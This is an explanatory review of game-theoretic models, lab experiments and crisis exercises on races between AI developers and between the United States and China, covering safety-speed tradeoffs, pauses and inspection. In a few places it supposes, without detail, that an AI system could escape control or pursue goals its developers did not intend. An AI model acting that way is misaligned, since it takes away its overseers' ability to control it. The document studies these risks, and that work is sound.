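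Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose, as in the example at the start, that winning is worth 100 units more than losing, and that a disaster would be 1,000 units worse than losing. Enmity is then 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.09, and a lead of 0.2 is more than enough for complete safety. The model's pessimistic results therefore apply mainly to leaders who think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. In the model, everyone also knows exactly how likely a disaster is. A leader who underestimated that risk would take too few precautions even with low enmity. And the teams choose only once, whereas in other models rivals can stop if they see the danger growing.

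### How careless developers can drive out careful ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate their best move. Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. Researchers have since had people play a version of the game in a laboratory.

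When the prize for finishing first is far larger than any profits along the way, those profits can be ignored. The table shows the average payoff of each choice per round of development, scaled so that a careful developer who wins the whole prize earns 1 per round.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

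Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. A careless developer beats a careful one and takes all of it, in less time, unless it has a setback. Both developers are better off being careful if

1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

But careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if it earns more against an even mix of careful and careless rivals:

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

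If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, these limits are about 0.33 and 0.78. When p is between them, developers end up careless even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful. At p = 0.6, for example, two careful developers earn 0.5 each and two careless ones earn 0.3 each, but a careless developer facing a careful one earns 0.6.

Below 0.33, developers are better off being careless even when all of them are. This result covers only the developers' interests, because the model leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the setback hurts the careful rival too. In that version, both limits stayed the same when the prize was large, because a careful rival that has lost the prize has very little else to lose.

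The upper limit depends heavily on the model's strange assumption that a careful developer gets none of the prize even if its careless rival fails. If the careful developer got the prize in that case, the upper limit would fall from 0.78 to about 0.54. The model also gives the whole prize to the faster developer, however small its advantage. If carelessness made developers only 1 per cent faster, the harmful range would still run from 0.01 to 0.67.

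The results are very different in a long race with good profits along the way, because developers have time to retaliate. Many do well by being careful until a rival is careless and copying that rival from then on. With the paper's example costs and no outside monitoring, this conditional strategy has the advantage once p exceeds 0.25, although developers would earn more by being careless until p reached 0.5. Whether the model supports stricter rules therefore depends partly on whether AI has a finish line that someone could soon reach. An intelligence explosion would be a short race for a huge prize, while the slow spread of AI through an economy looks more like a long race.

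### A dilemma or a problem of trust

RAND, an American research institute, has published a model of two countries racing to AGI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both develop it at a normal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which covers dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control. When its rival is cautious, a country gains by accelerating only if

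(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If it doesn't hold, they are in a coordination game, in which each is content to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

In the opening example, rushing brought an expected gain of 10 units and an expected loss of 20, so neither country would rush first. But either would rush if it expected the other to, because in RAND's model one rushing country does all the harm and a second adds none. This is a strong assumption. If a second country's rushing added another 20 units of expected loss, a country would do better to stay cautious even while its rival rushed ahead.

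The remedy depends on which game the countries are in. In a coordination game, inspections that prove each side is holding back could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that knew its rival was holding back would be even surer of gaining by racing, so an agreement would also need penalties or rewards. The harmful range in Han and colleagues' model includes both situations. When careless developers are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, a developer facing a careful rival gains by being careless only if p is below 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, developers are careless only because their rivals might be.

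Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Suppose a country would gain a net 10 units by rushing if AGI arrived in the current round. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, restraint is stable if careful development brings at least 1.1 units more in ordinary benefits per round than rushing. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 10 units. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when countries believe AGI is very near, even if they are wrong.

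A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), casts doubt on the value of repeated dealings. In its simplest model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give both the highest economic growth. Repeating the game makes their rivalry worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible when shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, build up over time. The two RAND papers reach different conclusions about whether repetition helps, so governments should not count on it.

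RAND's first model also assumes that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. That may fit China better than the United States, where the government has mostly let private firms set their own pace.

### More competitors

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

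| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know one another's capabilities, adding competitors raises the risk because the best two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room to slow down for safety. Extra teams make the race slightly safer only if teams know just their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

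Adding competitors also widens the harmful range in Han and colleagues' model, from 0.33–0.78 with two developers to 0.33–0.94 with five, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who wins. This result assumes that all developers compete equally with one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few developers had very many competitors and most had only a few, and found that careless behaviour became much less common. Their result may apply to the many companies that use and adapt AI, but it is weak evidence about a contest between two great powers.

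*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that wins, but the firms race anyway. In an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

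To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that safe AGI would be worth 10 units to the firm that built it, that a catastrophe would be worth −100 units to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100, or −3.2 units, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it, staying out is worth −12 units and joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −7.6, so the firm joins.

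The firm expects to lose 12 units to catastrophe either way, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't change its decision. The size of the disaster also has no effect on the decision in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. This result holds only if the firm's own choice has no effect on the risk. If joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 12 to 17 per cent, the firm in the example would do better to stay out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team sets its own risk, so a worse disaster makes the teams more careful.

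In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has more to spend on precautions. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. If the model also applies to countries, cutting a rival's supply of chips could slow it down but also make its AI less safe.

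The model also bears on the argument that any country that slows down will lose. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer pace, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rules that bind everyone let a firm be careful without falling behind, which may be one reason Amodei, Altman and Musk called for common rules in September 2026 while their companies were spending billions on the race. But an American president could not use the same method with China unless Beijing could check that American companies had slowed down.

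### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more, because a leader that discovers a rival close behind has to give up precautions to stay ahead. If that were generally true, publishing test results would be dangerous, and Kreps's hope that openness would calm a race to AGI would be mistaken.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, traced the result to the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. In their model of two states, luck plays a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

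1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, state 1 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 98 per cent if m is 20. Higher values of m usually make the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win it.

In this model, states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but take much greater risks when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the race is highly decisive, it is more dangerous for both sides to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, but that it is safer otherwise.

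The atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can add to the danger. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. They pressed on partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail.

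AI currently looks more like a race in which luck matters, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another. That is a reason to publish what each country can do. But an intelligence explosion could make small leads much more decisive, and publishing might then do harm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered cases in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions while both benefit from them. This seems closer to AI than a model in which only the winner's system is dangerous, since a Chinese or American system that came second could still escape control.

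*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may learn more about a new military technology in each period. A state then chooses whether to wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that masters the technology can use it without danger.

In this model, unlike Armstrong and colleagues', a close race can be safer. If the two states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it will gamble on AI it doesn't fully understand, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it has less reason to gamble. A state that is far behind, or less hostile, holds back. China is probably a capable follower in this sense, since its released models are four to nine months behind. American officials can measure that gap, but they can only guess how bad China's leaders think an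 American victory would be. If those leaders thought it would be nearly as bad as a disaster, keeping China slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up or leaving it far behind.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with enmity set at 0.3, both states can hold off from using the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but both always use it if the chance is below about 17 per cent. The example's other settings imply that cutting that risk from 22 to 16 per cent raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent, because the states stop holding off. Past a certain point, further improvements in safety do reduce the overall risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high.

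The proposal that rivals should share methods for controlling AI could increase the risk in some cases. If a method made a very dangerous system only somewhat less dangerous, it might persuade both governments to use a system they would otherwise have held back. If they were going to deploy the system anyway, any improvement would help.

### Whether safety costs speed

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down, and much of the danger in them comes from that assumption. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduced capability by only half a unit, the leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 could be twice as safe, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. If it reduced capability by a fifth of a unit, the leader could be completely safe. If precautions made a system more useful, competition would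 encourage developers to take them.

Competition does encourage some safety precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product, so fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident. A company whose AI system deletes a customer's files will soon lose that customer. An army has a similar reason to reject a drone that attacks its own side.

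But the paper also argues that frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers notice frequent product failures, but they can't easily tell whether a company has guarded against a catastrophe that has never happened, so they are unlikely to pay more for that protection. The assumption that safety slows development is therefore probably wrong for everyday reliability but roughly right for the precautions that matter most in these models, especially long tests that delay a release.

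## Models of when rivals would stop

In most of the models above, each team chooses its precautions once and then finds out who has won. Real developers can watch one another and change their plans. Several models from 2026 let rivals slow down or stop partway, so these models can be used to test company leaders' frequent claim that they would pause if everyone else did.

### The point at which both would stop

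*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, after which they cannot restart. It suggests that the model may also fit countries such as the United States and China. Each firm's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. Development also carries a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The more advanced firm's technology sets this rate for both, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they can safely use what they have built.

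Suppose that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Both will then have stopped by the first point at which, for two firms that are level,

proportional gain in profit from advancing = hazard rate.

Beyond this point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because the extra profit no longer makes up for the danger. Either firm can therefore stop there, knowing that the other will see this and stop too.

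For example, suppose the firms divide a fixed prize, and a firm at level x₁ facing a rival at level x₂ gets the share

e^(0.2x₁) / (e^(0.2x₁) + e^(0.2x₂)).

This is a logit formula, and the 0.2 measures how sensitive the shares are to a lead. When the firms are tied, advancing raises a firm's share at a proportional rate of 0.1. If the hazard rate at level t is 0.01t, it reaches 0.1 at t = 10, so neither firm goes beyond that level.

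The leading firm always reaches a lower bound of about t = 5.2. This is when the rate of gain for a firm whose rival was stuck at zero, 0.2/(e^(0.2t) + 1), would fall to the hazard rate. Several outcomes are possible between the two bounds. The firms either stop together at 10 or stop at different times before then.

The chance of disaster is 13 per cent in getting to 5.2 and 39 per cent in getting to 10. If both firms stop at 10, each has half the prize, the same as if neither had started. Firms can therefore run a large risk for no gain even when they have perfect information about when a rival stops.

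In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes the firms stop sooner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much gloomier result, in which a worse disaster only widens the range of conditions where rivals deploy AI at an expected loss. The results differ because in the first model, when one firm stops, its rival follows and the danger ends.

The hopeful result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems stayed dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that firms would respond to how fast the hazard was growing rather than how high it was. A severe but constant hazard would not stop them, because a firm that faces it whether or not it stops has little left to protect.

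### Slow news and distrust

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues for both. When the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the hazard rate is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Endless racing is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If it arrives faster, the firms always stop eventually. This condition is surprisingly easy to meet. With an average delay of 15 units, the rival would hear of a stop before disaster only once in 16 attempts, but a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of one is worth taking. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop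 first, so both hold out for a while. When news travels fast, they hold out only briefly, because a firm gains very little by stopping second.

So far each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. In a contest between countries, this might be a government whose leaders think the danger is a hoax. If a firm thinks its rival has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational (odds of 0.09), the same example gives these results:

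| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units of time | They may stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | They race until disaster |
| Less than 0.56 units | They may still race until disaster, but the chance has an upper limit that falls as news gets faster |

As firms become able to detect a rival's stop faster, early stopping first disappears and later returns, because there are two ways to stop. The firms can stop together at an agreed time, without waiting for proof, but each is then tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. When proof takes a long time, waiting for it is too dangerous, so both stop as agreed. When proof comes fairly quickly, waiting carries little risk, so both firms wait and neither stops. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that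 its rival follows, which is worthwhile only when the rival would learn of the stop very soon.

In this example, the harmful middle range exists only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent. Below about 5 per cent, even instant detection cannot prevent a race to disaster. The figures are this low because racing in the example almost certainly leads to ruin, so they are a poor guide to how much trust Washington and Beijing would need. The more useful finding is that an inspection system that is better than nothing, but still slow, could undermine an agreement that had rested on good faith.

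### Slowing down without stopping

Developers would more likely slow down until safety research caught up than stop forever. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, which is less than 1. There is a hazard only when the leading firm's technology goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Firms are "pacing" when they advance together at speed g, and racing when they advance at full speed.

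Let α be the proportional gain in profit from one more unit of a firm's own capability, and β the loss from one more unit of its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, averaged in a way that gives more weight to the near future:

| Hazard of racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

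The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that both firms get if both race. When the hazard is below this limit, both firms are better off racing and have no reason to agree to slow down. The upper limit is the extra growth that one firm gets from racing when its rival will race anyway. When the hazard is above this limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

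In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm earns 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, so it races too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. RAND's first model is the same kind of coordination game.

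Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, because pacing firms then give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would make pacing the stable outcome. But if the hazard grows in proportion to how far technology is ahead of safety, some racing remains possible however close g comes to 1. Firms already far ahead of safety knowledge may also keep racing, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before firms get that far ahead.

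The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so both could prefer to race even when the hazard is far too high for everyone else. In that case, better information about rivals would not help.

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm that cheats has time to get ahead. If rivals see a model only after a lag L, a firm that races in secret gains a lead of (1 − g)L before they can respond. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.6 units of time. Above that range, pacing is possible with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by working inside companies and reporting on unreleased models.

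### Knowing a rival's strength and seeing it stop

These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. But the teams in their model choose only once, so a rival never gets a chance to respond to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, information that a rival has stopped or slowed down is useful because there is still time to follow.

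The United States and China know much more about each other's AI capabilities than about each other's current pace of development. Tests of released models show how far behind a developer was, but not whether it has since slowed down. A benchmark result may therefore encourage both sides to hurry, while regular access to each other's data centres could let them stop. Inspectors would probably learn about capabilities as well, so a government could not check whether its rival had slowed down without revealing something about its own capabilities.

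### Why three laboratories race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify a race among three AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. The table shows the results if the companies race, if a common rule sets the same research effort for all three to maximise their combined value, and if only one of two causes of racing disappears.

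| | Share of compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Progress continues under the common rule, even with such a tiny share, because the model assumes that total compute doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, it could lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent at best.

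The three laboratories race for two reasons. First, they are competing for commercial leadership, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe would ruin all three, but each laboratory counts only its own loss and so ignores two-thirds of the harm that its speed adds.

Gan measures both effects by how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, the hazard must fall by 0.25 percentage points, which only makes up for getting the profits a month later. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm requires three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. The contest adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

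The contest looks like the main cause only when it is removed first. Doing so closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, whereas removing it after the other cause closes 39 per cent, because the two causes multiply each other. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. How hard they race is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a result.

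### Audits, restraint and open publication

The voluntary White House accord on safeguards and audits sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each laboratory gains as much from hurrying as before. If audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories would still put the remaining 75 per cent of their compute into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent. Audits can still be worth having, since a 21-point reduction is large. The model does not account for how well the audits work.

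Restraint by one laboratory alone would not achieve much either. If it cut its capability research to the common rule's level, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent.

In Gan's model, complete open publication would slow the race to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would have the same knowledge and nobody could get ahead. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, because that research would advance every laboratory's systems, including its own. In practice, laboratories publish late and only in part, which restores some of the reward for speed. Gan also interprets the danger as AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, so the result leaves out criminals or hostile governments who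 might misuse published research.

Many of the inputs are judgements about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. The contest then explains 44 per cent of the gap, averaged over the two orders, down from 65 per cent. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the uncounted harm alone would make the laboratories go faster than the assumed pace. The exact figures therefore deserve little confidence, though a common rule still lowers the risk when it starts at 25 per cent.

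### A pause between two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and is not bound by the common rule. Because the rule slows the leader, the rival overtakes it after about 14 months. Some domestic safety rules increase the global danger when a rival is racing. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, lowers the danger from the leading country's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the global danger from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous and the rival can catch up.

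The leader still does not have to race. If it pauses for a year at the start and keeps working on safety, the global danger falls from 80 to 29 per cent. It can pause for longer than its six-month lead because the rival initially progresses mostly by absorbing the leader's ideas, and has less to absorb as it catches up. But this result assumes that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the year's pause lowers the danger only from 99 to 94 per cent.

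A pause by both countries could last longer, and a two-year one would lower the danger to 7 per cent under the same hopeful assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The obstacle is that a country could gain by cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 units from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. If inspectors had a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating would also be worth about 2.5 on average, so detection need not be close to certain to deter it.

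But inspectors have to detect cheating before the cheat catches up, and this gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme can advance faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, and in the example they cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Matching safety research in both countries extends this limit to about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

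Closer rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the example's monitoring cost. Export controls could therefore make a pause easier to police, even if they made China less willing to agree to one.

Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. With the scenario's own risk levels, an agreement can hold only between about the sixth and the tenth month of a pause. Before then, racing is so deadly that a country would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. At the lower starting risk of 25 per cent, the agreement fails almost immediately at the same monitoring cost. In the main example, a follower that cheated would gain only a temporary lead, since the leader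 would still finish first after restarting. The pause is in danger only if a country could do something valuable with that temporary lead.

Inspectors would also need methods that both governments accept. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before the technology does. It does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should follow when one detects a violation.

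## Experiments, exercises and surveys

In the models above, rivals calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a small race for money and recorded their choices. The game is a version of the contest between careful and careless developers that Han had modelled with other colleagues.

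### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired each with a stranger, and asked them to act as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved the player one and a half. Unsafe also paid more points in every round:

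| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps then won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds ran a 30 per cent risk.

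The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made by 338 people from the second round onward. People chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other groups.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured with six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing that many people opened with Unsafe. That group took more risks than the others, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

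Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference, which is odd. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, opening with Safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90 per cent, while at 60 per cent the equilibrium strategies open with Unsafe. The size of the prize may explain part of this. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win all 100 points. Even at the highest risk level, in a nine-round race, that move brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and still raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

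### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest of the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed version of their analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (e^0.607, where 0.607 is the coefficient) for a player who had just played Safe and whose position in the race was average. If such a player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, the rival's move raises that to about 65 per cent.

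The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker, although the paper's title is based on it. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This effect disappeared after the player's own Unsafe move. It was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out what the player had done in the first round.

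The game's rules might produce such an effect even if players did not fear losing. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher pay for Unsafe moves without risk. A real laboratory in second place would not have this protection, because its own system could still escape control.

These findings are also weaker evidence because they are exploratory, meaning that the researchers decided to look for them after seeing some of the results. Someone who tests 20 unrelated patterns, none of them real, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5 per cent threshold (1 − 0.95²⁰). Registering the tests in advance guards against this. In the form of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the coefficient for copying fell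 to 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly missed the threshold. Copying is still plausible, since people often behave this way in repeated games, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also warn against reading the result as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival and played for the same prize. Measuring the effect of racing would have required some participants to develop the technology alone, or with much less to gain from finishing first.

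### Risk to oneself and risk to everyone

A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI would hurt everyone.

If one player's carelessness could ruin both, behaviour could change in either direction. A player in the experiment could eliminate the risk of a setback by always choosing Safe. With a shared risk, caution would protect players less, so a selfish player would have less reason to be careful. But some people who will gamble with their own two pounds would hesitate to gamble with a stranger's. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge the limitation and suggest that later experiments test monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

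The participants were also very different from the people who decide national AI policy. Their average age was 28, and 44 per cent were South African. The session lasted about 20 minutes, and the maximum bonus was £5. Players could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or consult an adviser. The instructions described companies in a technological race and did not mention countries. The result is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that people will slow down just because the danger is greater.

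### Officials and experts in simulated crises

Crisis exercises use more suitable players. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

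The game's developers have run it for years and see some behaviour repeatedly. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), technology companies in the game generally end up racing, and they stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. This makes the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a little more believable, since some experienced people do choose to attack when they are losing. But attacking is easier in a game, because players don't have to live with the retaliation.

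*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants act as a committee of senior American officials during a national security crisis caused by advanced AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the committee has to recommend a response for the United States. The exercises can reveal gaps in American planning, but they are weaker evidence about how Beijing would respond, because the committee represents only the American side.

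RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so about 13 people took part at a time. That is a lot of work for games of this kind, but only about six runs per scenario. The report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) on one scenario, Robot Insurgency, draws on four runs. If, for example, two of four groups recommended a military strike, the true rate among all possible groups could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent, even if the four were a fair sample.

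The main problem is that designers and moderators decide what the players' choices lead to, and more runs would not solve it. In the Paris session, the American chip ban made an invasion more likely because the moderator ruled that it did. A moderator who thought export controls deterred China could have lowered the odds instead. The share of sessions that end in war depends on the game and its players, so it cannot be used as the probability of a real war. The exercises are better at identifying possibilities that a planner had not considered, which researchers can then investigate. For instance, they can check company records to see whether companies neglect the safety work they promise to governments.

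### An experiment with race language

Leaders often present AI as a contest with China, and one randomised experiment tested whether such messages change what Americans want. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by a research group then at Oxford, told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, while a comparison group read none. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

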